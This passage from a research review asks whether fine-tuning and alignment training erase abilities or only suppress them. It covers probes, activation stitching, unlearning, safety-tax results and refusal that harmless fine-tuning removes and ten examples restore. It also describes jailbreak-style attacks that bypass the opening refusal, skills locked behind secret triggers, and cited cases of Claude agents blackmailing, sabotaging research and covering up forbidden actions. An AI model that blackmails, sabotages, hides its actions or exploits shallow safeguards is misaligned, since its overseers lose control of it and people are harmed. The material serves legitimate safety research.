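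A probe could also work out such a number for itself. If the activity for a country's name reflects how rich the country is, a regression can turn wealth into a fair guess at many other statistics, even if the model holds no estimate of them. To look for signs of use, the researchers had the aligned models say which of two countries or occupations ranked higher on an attribute, for up to 15,000 pairs. They summarized the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score s so that the probability of choosing i over j is

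e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

For two attributes of occupations, IQ and the percentage of women, these scores correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions, so the probe had found something that matches the model's choices. But the models normally refuse these comparisons too, so the result doesn't show that the hidden estimates affect ordinary conversations. The model and the probe may also both rely on a simpler clue, such as income.

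### Readable but not used

Researchers have several controls for these problems, and each leaves a different possibility open.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and retrain the probe | The probe can fit any labels | True labels may go together with certain words |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | The probe reads only wording | The model may not use the rest of the information |
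| Test on facts absent from the training data | The probe learned the facts from its labels | The probe may combine simpler clues |
| Apply the base model's probe unchanged | Post-training supplied the information | Both models may hold it without using it |
| Change the activity and observe the answer | The model never uses the information | The change may bring in new information |

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied several of these controls to six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes and simple classifiers based on word sequences both separated the human and AI texts well. The models' answers did not, and the models often rated the human texts as more likely to come from an AI. Because word sequences were enough to separate the texts, the probes' success does not show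 that the models had formed a judgment about authorship.

Laubrock measured the answers by their sensitivity,

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a negative value means that the order is reversed. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, about the same as a fall in AUC from 0.50 to 0.40. In the two models with a saved copy from each training stage, the change came during SFT. Laubrock exchanged activity between the base and SFT versions and found that, from the middle layers on, the change lay at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question. Post-training had mainly altered how the model turned its reading of the text into an answer.

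The other main task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. So a gap between a probe and a model's answers can exist before any alignment. Researchers who blame alignment for such a gap need to show that the base model used the information better.

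Laubrock also tested whether training could connect readable information to the answer. Laubrock trained the base model OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of who had written a news text. The added judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. A probe trained on the base model's activity for news texts made the same reversal. This shared mistake suggests that training had linked the answer to a feature the base model already had. Similarly, the errors that Tan's projection shared with the base model suggested recovery.

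### Supplying a precursor's activity

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested more directly whether models use such information, with a method they call activation stitching. They ran the same text through a fine-tuned model and its precursor, the version before fine-tuning. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the precursor's, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers complete the answer. Across 13 pairs of models, these later layers tended to behave as the precursor had, though the layer at which this happened varied by model and behavior. Most of the resulting text was fluent.

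One pair consisted of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which also made its answers to unrelated questions harmful. The copy gave misaligned answers 35 percent of the time. When it received the original model's activity at layer 10 of 28, the rate fell to 4 percent. Random noise of the same size left the rate between 23 and 39 percent at every layer tested, so the effect depended on the content of the activity and not on the disturbance. Aligned models could lose improvements from post-training in the same way. Their scores on TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by almost half when they received their base models' activity.

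The fine-tuned model's later layers can evidently still process the precursor's activity, which agrees with Du's finding that base activity works in post-trained models. But the precursor does the early part of the computation, so it may supply an ability that the fine-tuned model has lost, as with the pretrained layers put back to restore variety.

Sharma and Trivedi checked for this in models that other researchers had deliberately trained to forget a restricted subject, which differs from ordinary alignment. Stitching restored the models' scores on multiple-choice questions. The pair then gave the precursor the same questions with the options in a different order. One stitched model chose the letter correct in the precursor's version 64 percent of the time and the letter correct in its own version only 12 percent of the time, because the precursor's activity had carried the answer in.

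The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activations to test what knowledge remained. Guessing would give 25 percent, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 23 and 28 percent. A probe that predicted the letter of the correct answer scored 67 percent on the original model and 33, 32 and 53 percent on three models that had gone through different unlearning methods. A probe that judged each option separately scored 63 percent on the original and 48, 51 and 59 percent on the other three. Some knowledge survived by both measures, but the loss in the first two unlearned models looks nearly complete with the first probe and much smaller with the second.

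## Reading comprehension, translation and reasoning: losses not shown to be recoverable

Sharma and Trivedi's probes left it unclear how much knowledge survived deliberate unlearning, and it is similarly unclear whether whole skills survive alignment training. Preference training sharply lowered one model's scores in reading comprehension and translation, and safety training did the same to several other models' reasoning scores. The main experiments measured these drops but did not test whether prompting or retraining could reverse them.

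These regressions are the strongest candidates for real loss. The drops are large and tend to grow with more training. Unlike training with a LoRA adapter, most of this training could also change every weight, so it did not keep the original model intact.

### Reading and translation fall as reward rises

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported an early case in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (they are not the group that compared base and aligned models token by token). They first trained the open base model OpenLLaMA 3B on conversations with ChatGPT, then applied a simple form of RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

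As the average reward rose from about 5 to 6.75, the F1 score for reading comprehension fell from about 17 to 11 percent, and the BLEU score for French-to-English translation fell from about 30 to 5 on a 100-point scale. These figures are approximate because Lin and colleagues present the results as graphs. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose and then fell, but only by about one point. All these comparisons start from the instruction-tuned model, so they don't measure any damage from instruction tuning itself.

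Reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse as the reward rose. This looks more like the gradual loss of individual facts in Palit's experiments than the sudden collapse that reversed itself.

However, both scores depend on the form of an answer as well as its content. F1 compares the words in the model's answer with those in a short reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and R is the share of words in the reference that appear in the model's answer. Suppose the reference is "Denver Broncos". A model that writes only those two words scores 100 percent. A correct 20-word answer that includes both words scores 18 percent, and a 34-word one scores 11 percent. Longer answers alone could therefore produce a drop as large as the one Lin and colleagues measured. The medical model that Chen, Wang and colleagues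 studied had a similar problem.

Length is a less likely explanation for the translation result. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also appear in a reference translation. If the model still translated equally well and only added remarks, its output would have to be about six times as long for the score to fall from 30 to 5. The model might instead have started replying to the French sentences without translating them, which would be suppression. A prompt with a few solved examples could test for both problems, as could a grader that looks for the correct answer anywhere in the output.

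### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues compared many ways to reduce the damage, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only an adapter. These methods kept the scores higher, but they also lowered the reward. The best trade-off usually came from averaging the weights after training:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Interpolating between the weights from before and after RLHF in only the first eight of the network's 26 layers improved both reading comprehension and reward. The other 18 layers kept their weights from after RLHF, so they could still support better reading comprehension when the early layers changed.

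The researchers also tested a version that uses different values of α for different parts of the network. On Zephyr 7B β, a model trained with DPO, this version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 percent and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on general instructions also rose, from 8.1 to 9.3 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the alignment tax.

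Recovering abilities by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF is weak evidence that the abilities survived RLHF, because the earlier weights may supply what the later ones lack, as they may when weights are blended to restore calibration.

OpenLLaMA's pretraining data are public, so the researchers could also mix some of that text into the RLHF stage. They added at most four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, or 1.6 billion tokens from a collection of 1.2 trillion. This worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for translation and common sense. Mixing in the text was a way to prevent the loss, and the paper reports no attempt to retrain the finished model on reading or translation. We therefore don't know how much of either drop would remain after a serious attempt at recovery.

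### Safety training and reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found large capability losses in models that reason before they answer. Their main test used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from Qwen's 32-billion-parameter instruct model. They fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over one of two sets of about 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired every harmful question with the same short thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about harmful questions.

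| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The drop after SafeChain on AIME, a mathematics competition, is three problems out of only 30. The drop on MATH500 after DirectRefusal is much harder to attribute to chance, since it is 214 problems out of 500.

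Training on direct refusals lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points and training on reasoned ones lowered it by 7.1, but the two models also differed in safety. The one trained on SafeChain still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the test questions. Training another reasoning model, LIMO 32B, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA accuracy from 49.5 to 41.4 percent without making it safer. Its rate of harmful answers was 29.5 percent before and 30.5 percent after.

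The best argument for real loss is that DirectRefusal left s1.1 below the instruct model on all three tests. If safety training had only suppressed the habit of long reasoning, we might expect the model to fall only to the instruct model's level.

But suppression can also push a model below its starting point. Sheikh's drilled model fell far below its base model, and five updates restored nearly all of its accuracy. DirectRefusal could have a similar effect by teaching the model to answer after one sentence of thinking. On a mathematics problem, it might then skip the working that the instruct model would have written out.

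Two of Sheikh's tests would help show whether the lost reasoning is recoverable: opening the reasoning block while keeping the model from ending it early, and training briefly on reasoned answers to ordinary chat prompts. The main experiments in *Safety Tax* include neither. These methods might not restore reasoning in its models, because Huang and colleagues changed every weight, while the damage in the models Sheikh restored was confined to an adapter.

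### Safety examples in the model's own words

SafeChain did the least damage to a model trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, lowering its GPQA score by only one point. SafeChain's reasoning also came from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data might do less harm when they resemble the model's own writing. Huang later tested this idea with Xie and other colleagues in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

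The researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 to rewrite the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3 percent of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
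|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

DirectRefusal had a similar but smaller effect on the 32-billion-parameter version. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4 to 47.0 percent with the original examples and to 60.1 percent with the rewritten ones.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0 percent with no rewritten examples to 66.4 percent when all were rewritten. The model's solutions to math problems also stayed closer to those it had written before safety training.

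Xie and colleagues conclude that this shift in the model's writing is a main cause of the lost accuracy. Their similarity scores, which compare the model's solutions before and after training, are weak evidence for this, because a model that starts to give short, bad solutions for any reason will score low on both similarity and accuracy. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the data directly. But rewriting may also have made the thoughts in DirectRefusal longer and more varied, which could have helped by itself. The gain was only 3.4 points for STAR-1, whose original examples already contained careful reasoning.

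Rewriting the data prevents a loss, although Xie and colleagues describe the higher scores as a recovery. The model that scored 48.7 percent is a separate copy, trained from the same starting point as the one that scored 18.5 percent. Its score shows that a single network can learn to refuse and keep most of its reasoning ability. Only a test on the damaged copy could show whether it still has that ability.

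Some of the damaged models' scores suggest that part of the drop is not lost ability. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3 percent, below the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing. Many of its answers were therefore probably missing, cut off or in a form the grader could not use. The test allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, which may have lowered the model's score even before safety training. It scored 28.7 percent then, half the 57.4 percent of the instruct model it came from. A higher limit and a count of unfinished answers would show how much of the drop came from such failures.

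### Removing part of the weight change

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, such as medical questions, and then tried to repair the resulting damage. Both models had already gone through alignment training, but this fine-tuning was not part of it.

For each weight matrix, the method splits the change that fine-tuning made into components, as Palit and colleagues did with OLMo:

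Δ = W_ft − W_base = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here s_i is the size of a component, and v_i and u_i are its input and output directions. The method keeps only the components larger than a threshold τ and adds them back to the original weights:

W* = W_base + Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ, for s_i > τ

For a square matrix, τ is about 2.86 times the median s_i. The new task should produce a few large components, while random variation between training batches should produce many small ones. Formulas from random matrix theory give τ as the best cutoff between the two. The calculation requires no data or further training.

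By contrast, Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of each change. Both results can be right if different kinds of training cause damage through different parts of the change.

Abro and Tahir tested each of the 14 fine-tuned models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had dropped by at least three points and 55 had risen by at least three. They measured repair much as Sheikh measured recovery, except that 100 percent means a return to the original model's score. They also measured how much of the side gains and the new skill each method preserved.

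| Method | Damage repaired | Side gains kept | New-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only large components | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Blend old and new weights | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Prune 90 percent of the change | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

In the worst case, training on medical questions lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. The method reversed 87.6 percent of that drop, which implies a score of about 82 percent.

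The repaired 81 percent shows that most of the damage was unnecessary, because the models could keep almost all of the new skill without it. It is not the share of ability that survived fine-tuning, because this method also relies on the original weights.

### Relearning that damages other skills

A more direct test is to train a damaged model further on the missing skill and see whether its performance returns to the old level. Lin, Huang and Xie's groups did not report such a test on their aligned models. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *ReSI-Math* after reinforcement learning on mathematics. That is a form of post-training, but it does not aim to align a model with human preferences or make it safer.

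The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on one problem at a time. After training on the first problem, the model solved it in 16 of 16 attempts. After training on two more problems, it solved the first in only 11 of 16. By then it also solved a family of four related problems, two of which it had trained on, in 64 of 64 attempts. They then trained the model on the first problem again.

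| Further updates | First problem | Related family | 192 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 16 | 64 of 64 | 78.1% |
| 25 | 10 of 16 | 22 of 64 | 74.0% |
| 125 | 16 of 16 | 24 of 64 | 71.9% |
| 200 | 16 of 16 | 23 of 64 | 75.0% |

The model now failed most attempts at the family, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 86.8 to 84.8 percent. A recovery test on the first problem alone would have missed these losses and counted the result as a complete success. After 25 updates, the family's score had already collapsed, while the score on the first problem had not yet improved.

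The retraining doesn't show whether the model had partly lost the first solution or only stopped producing it reliably. One clue would be whether relearning was faster than the original learning, but the two speeds can't be compared. Relearning first reached 16 of 16 after 125 updates, and Cui and colleagues report results from the original training only for the start and update 500.

The researchers also did not try to restore performance on the family of four problems. A collapse within 25 updates resembles the sudden drops that proved reversible in other experiments, so suppression is a reasonable guess. Training briefly on one of the four problems would be a fair test. If the other three came back, the model must have retained some ability that the brief training did not supply. The researchers would also need to recheck the first problem, in case the second recovery undid the first.

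## Refusal undone and restored by a few examples

Several experiments have properly tested whether a model can recover refusal, but no one has done this for the models that got worse at translation or reasoning. Refusing harmful requests is the main behavior that safety training adds. In these experiments, a little fine-tuning makes a safety-trained model answer such requests, and a handful of examples makes it refuse again. The experiments test both whether the weakened model can still refuse and whether safety training ever removed the behavior it was meant to prevent.

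### Ten refusals

Before their work on invented biographies, Zheng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured safety as the percentage of harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark that did not get a harmful answer. The model's safety fell from 100 percent to 0 after a very small amount of fine-tuning, although safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples.

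To restore refusal, the researchers collected ten harmful requests and had the model from before the weakening write a refusal to each. They trained the weakened model on these examples for ten passes, and its safety rose to about 99 percent.

This looks like spurious forgetting, but the score covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also do well. Ten refusals might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that never had any safety training. The biography experiments avoided this problem by keeping the tested facts out of the retraining data, but that is hard to do with refusals because they are so similar. A fair control would be to give the same ten examples to the base version of Llama 2 and measure how often it then refused.

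### Harmless fine-tuning

Refusal can also weaken unintentionally. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary instructions with no harmful content. They tested each model as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows how often the Llama versions gave harmful answers and their accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent.

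| Llama version | Measure | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Harmful answers | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| | MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| 256 safety examples | Harmful answers | 0.0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| | MMLU | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| 10,000 safety examples | Harmful answers | 0.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| | MMLU | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |

Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0 percent in both model families after the smaller fine-tuning. After the larger one, 50 examples were enough to restore refusal.

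Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general ability as mild. That fits Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU after the smaller fine-tuning, but Llama lost 14 to 16. The repair did little to restore MMLU scores. In the two Llama versions with extra safety training, it raised them by 2.1 and 0.5 points after the larger fine-tuning, leaving both more than 30 points below their original scores. One of them also lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Such benchmarks usually compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, so a repaired model could start refusing ordinary requests without its scores showing it.

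The researchers also looked for refusal inside the weakened model. At the first position of the answer, they converted the activity after each layer into logits and calculated

m = (highest logit of any refusing token) − (highest logit of any complying token)

In the safe model, m became positive near the output. In the weakened model, the refusing logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the complying logit rose earlier and higher. This suggests the fine-tuning outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it.

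Copying the safe model's final-layer activity into the weakened model restored 96.9 percent of the difference in m. A high figure is unsurprising here, because the final layer's activity determines the first token almost directly. Copying it brings in the safe model's decision, much as activation stitching brought in a precursor's answers.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior without erasing it. They measured how improbable various texts were under six models before and after fine-tuning. The scores before and after correlated at 0.77 or higher on harmful texts and at 0.55 or lower on ordinary instructions. But the correlation would be 1 if every harmful text became more probable by the same factor, so a high correlation doesn't show that the model still tends to refuse.

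### The first few tokens

Refusal may change so easily because much of safety training affects only the start of an answer. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment. Once an answer has begun without a refusal, the model may continue it much as its base model would.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, who credit the discovery to Qi and colleagues, measured the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. At each position in the answer, they calculated the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base:

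D = Σ_v π_aligned(v) · log [ π_aligned(v) / π_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. On harmful requests, D fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later.

They attribute the decline to how models learn from text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error across all tokens. They argue that the learning signal is strongest for the first tokens, which depend on less preceding text and influence everything after them. The signal weakens at later positions, so training leaves the base model's preferences there largely in place.

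A simpler explanation may account for much of the same pattern. Training pushes up the logit of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a 2 percent chance of opening its reply to a harmful request, so that 1 − p is 0.98. After "Sorry, I can't help with", the model might already give "that" a 97 percent chance, and 1 − p is only 0.03. The base model can already continue a refusal once one has started. If every training answer refuses from its first word, the model also sees no examples of stopping after it has begun to comply.

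Some safety preference does survive at later positions. Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favored more than the aligned model did:

z_new = z_aligned − α (z_base − z_aligned)

This is similar to proxy-tuning, except that it exaggerates the effect of alignment instead of transferring it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reduced the success rate of an attack that bypasses the opening refusal from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, while most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two points. After the opening, the aligned model must therefore still have differed from its base in a way that counters the attack, but too little to stop it without this exaggeration.

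If the opening words of an answer matter so much, starting with a refusal should restore safety. Guo and colleagues had the weakened Llama models begin every answer with words like "I'm sorry". Without any change to the weights, harmful answers fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with 10,000. The researchers argue that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge. But the phrase supplies the decision to refuse, just as the instruction to GPT-5 supplied the decision not to give advice. A model that had kept its judgment would still answer a harmless question after the forced apology.

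### The symmetry argument

Recovery tests on useful skills rest on a principle that also applies to harmful ones:

1. Suppose a model stops showing an ability and further training brings it back. If that training was too small or too unrelated to teach the ability, the model must have kept it. This is why the mathematics of Sheikh's drilled model counts as suppressed.
2. A safety-trained model refuses harmful requests, but answers many of them after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Those instructions contained no harmful information, so the model must already have had what it needed to answer.
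3. Safety training had therefore suppressed the harmful ability without removing it.
4. The weakened model no longer refuses, but ten refusals make it refuse again across a whole benchmark.
5. By the same principle, the weakened model had kept the ability to refuse, and the fine-tuning had only suppressed it.

If fast recovery proves that a useful skill survived, step 3 must also hold. If step 5 also holds, the model contains both responses, and a small amount of training determines which one it gives.

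The evidence for step 3 is strong. It resembles Sheikh's control, in which chat examples with almost no mathematics restored mathematical reasoning, and it agrees with the finding that probes can recover facts a model refuses to state. However, the benchmarks measure whether a judge considers an answer unsafe, not whether the answer is correct or would work. They show that the model stopped refusing and could give answers with some substance, but those answers may fall well short of expert help.

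Developers who want harmful knowledge to be absent, not just suppressed, need a different method. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic describes a way to isolate knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses in separate modules of a model, which developers can switch on or off. When a module is off, a small amount of fine-tuning should restore less of its knowledge, provided that the knowledge has not also spread to the rest of the network.

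### Where the symmetry breaks

Step 5 is weaker than step 3 because refusal may be a much simpler behavior than a skill. A model can refuse thousands of different requests in nearly the same words, while different mathematics problems generally need different answers. Ten examples are too few to teach mathematics but might be enough to teach refusal. Recovery of refusal from ten examples is evidence of suppression only if a model without safety training would need many more to learn it.

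Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that refusal is simpler. For each example i, they calculated the gradient g_i, which shows how the log probability of the desired answer responds to small changes in the weights. They then averaged over N examples:

F = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F gives the sensitivity in the direction that affects the answers most. Across the network's weight matrices, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49 percent of the total sensitivity over the top 64 directions for refusals, and 27 percent for science questions. Part of the difference may arise because the refusals resemble one another, but this similarity would also make refusal easy to teach.

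The MMLU scores support the same conclusion, since 50 safety examples restored refusal but hardly any of the lost accuracy. However, the comparison is unfair because the examples demonstrated refusal, not how to answer test questions. Giving the damaged model 50 correctly answered questions from other subjects would show whether its accuracy also recovers quickly.

Anyone with modest skill and computing power can download an open model and fine-tune it to restore an ability that needs only a little training. With a closed model, the same ability may be just as present in the weights but much harder to reach, because the developer decides who may train the model and can check the data and monitor the results. This protection is incomplete if customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service. Bach and colleagues note in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration* that earlier researchers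 made OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently unsafe with ten adversarial examples.

Developers and users both want a suppressed useful skill back, and whoever restores it first can share the result, but their interests can conflict over refusal. A developer can repair its own copy of a model with 50 examples but can't repair a copy that someone else has downloaded and wants to keep unsafe. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may weaken refusal without noticing, and then has to run safety tests as well as repair the model.

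Refusal also has to be more reliable than most skills. A model that solves 99 percent of mathematics problems is excellent, but an attacker can keep trying until a refusal fails. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Real attempts are not independent, so this only illustrates why a recovery to 99 percent means less for safety than for mathematics.

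### Alignment training that reaches further

Refusal of plainly harmful requests is only one product of alignment training, and other trained behaviors may change the model more deeply. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models act as agents and can blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach a goal. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining in situations this training did not cover. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

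Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well only reduced its misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent of trials. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller dataset, in which users faced the dilemma and the assistant advised them, worked at least as well and also improved results on a broader alignment test. When the researchers didn't rewrite this advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate was 19 percent.

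Training models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was itself aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would survive the kind of benign fine-tuning that weakened refusal in Guo's models.

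*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has the same gap. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on an unfamiliar benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic acknowledges that the project did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

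Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues describe training that helped mainly in familiar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

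Training that carries over to new situations may still be easy to undo. A model could behave well in every kind of dilemma and lose that behavior after a small amount of fine-tuning, just as Llama 2 went from refusing every request in a benchmark to refusing none. Researchers could test this by applying the same harmless fine-tuning to a model trained on reasoned advice and one trained only on examples of good behavior, then comparing how much each changed.

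## When a loss should be called real: the cases compared

Refusal is the last of the nine regressions compared here. For each one, the table gives the strongest recovery test researchers ran, how much came back, and what remains unexplained.

| What regressed | Strongest recovery test | How much came back | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented people, after fine-tuning on new people | Retraining on half the old questions and testing on the rest | Accuracy rose from about 11% to 96% | Why about 4% of the answers stayed missing |
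| Competition mathematics, after brief fine-tuning on instructions or puzzles | 20 updates on reasoned answers with almost no mathematics | 97–98% of the gap | Whether this holds when training changes every weight |
| Chess in the chat model GPT-4o | Three examples and a repeated game record | Play almost as good as an older completion model's | How well GPT-4o's own base model plays |
| Restraint in giving advice, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | One added instruction | The whole deficit | Whether GPT-5 can tell when someone wants advice |
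| Variety of poems, after SFT and DPO | Asking for several answers with probabilities | Score rose from 11% to about 30%; the base model had 45% | Whether the same answers return in the same proportions |
| Calibration, after post-training | A projection fitted without correct answers | Error on one test fell from 0.173 to 0.039; the base model had 0.031 | Whether the model can use this information in its own answers |
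| Reading comprehension and translation, after RLHF | None on the damaged model | Unknown | How much of the drop comes from the form of the answers |
| Reasoning, after safety training | None on the damaged models | Unknown | How many answers were cut off or unfinished |
| Refusal, after a little fine-tuning | Training on ten refusals | Safety score rose from 0 to about 99% | Whether ten refusals would also teach refusal from nothing |

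Every ability that researchers tried to restore came back at least in part. The two cases without a recovery test look the most like real loss, so the lack of a proven loss among the nine cases may only reflect which tests people ran.

Several of the abilities that came back had dropped abruptly, within 150 updates for the biographies and 20 for mathematics. Translation got worse over ten rounds of RLHF, and the slow loss of factual knowledge that Palit and colleagues measured did not reverse. An abrupt drop suggests that an ability can be recovered but doesn't prove it. Training on 100 harmless examples lowered one Llama model's MMLU accuracy by about 14 points, and nobody has shown that this accuracy comes back.

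Models recovered facts more completely than they recovered distributions over answers. A factual question has a right answer, so a model that answers a held-out question correctly has probably kept the fact. Variety and calibration depend on the probabilities of many answers, and a model can produce every missing answer again without restoring the original probabilities.

Old skills also survived better than newly taught ones. In Sheikh's experiments, a stress test eliminated newly taught multiplication but left competition mathematics intact in the once-trained model.

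*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another model that regained an old skill, this time one it had mostly stopped showing after heavy training on a different subject. The model, Goedel-Prover-V2, is Qwen3-32B further trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, in which a computer can check every proof. On a general test of calling software tools, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4 percent and the specialized model 4.6 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the specialized model on 100 examples of searching a library of theorems while writing a proof. Its score on the general test rose to 83.8 percent, although the test used different tools and a different format from those examples.

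This was not alignment training. The recovery training was also heavier than "100 examples" suggests, because the model saw each example 128 times. Giving the same 100 examples to a similar model that had never used tools would show how much the examples taught.

### Three criteria for a lost ability

Researchers disagree about how much help a model may receive before its recovery stops counting as evidence that it kept the ability.

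Roitman's textbook uses prompts to distinguish suppression from loss. If careful wording or a few solved examples in the prompt restore the ability, the model has only suppressed it. If even many examples fail, the model has forgotten it, which Roitman calls irreversible without retraining. But the textbook elsewhere lists fine-tuning among the ways to reverse suppression, so its test could classify a suppressed ability as forgotten.

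The textbook offers two other checks. In the first, the tester runs the base model on the same task and infers forgetting if the base model succeeds and the fine-tuned model fails completely. But a suppressed ability can produce the same result. The second check uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The tester infers forgetting if perplexity on pretraining data rises sharply. But this average over general text could miss the loss of one skill, and it could also rise because chat training changed the model's style.

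Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights. This criterion can give a different result from Roitman's when a developer has trained a model to show a skill only if the prompt contains a secret phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would conclude that the model had forgotten the skill. Dingeto acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some abilities that count as erased under this definition.

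Zheng and colleagues, Wang, and Sheikh also accept recovery by light fine-tuning as evidence that a capability was suppressed rather than lost. All three criteria give the same result when a prompt alone restores the capability, as it did for GPT-5's restraint in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*. They give different results for Sheikh's drilled model after the stress test on puzzles.

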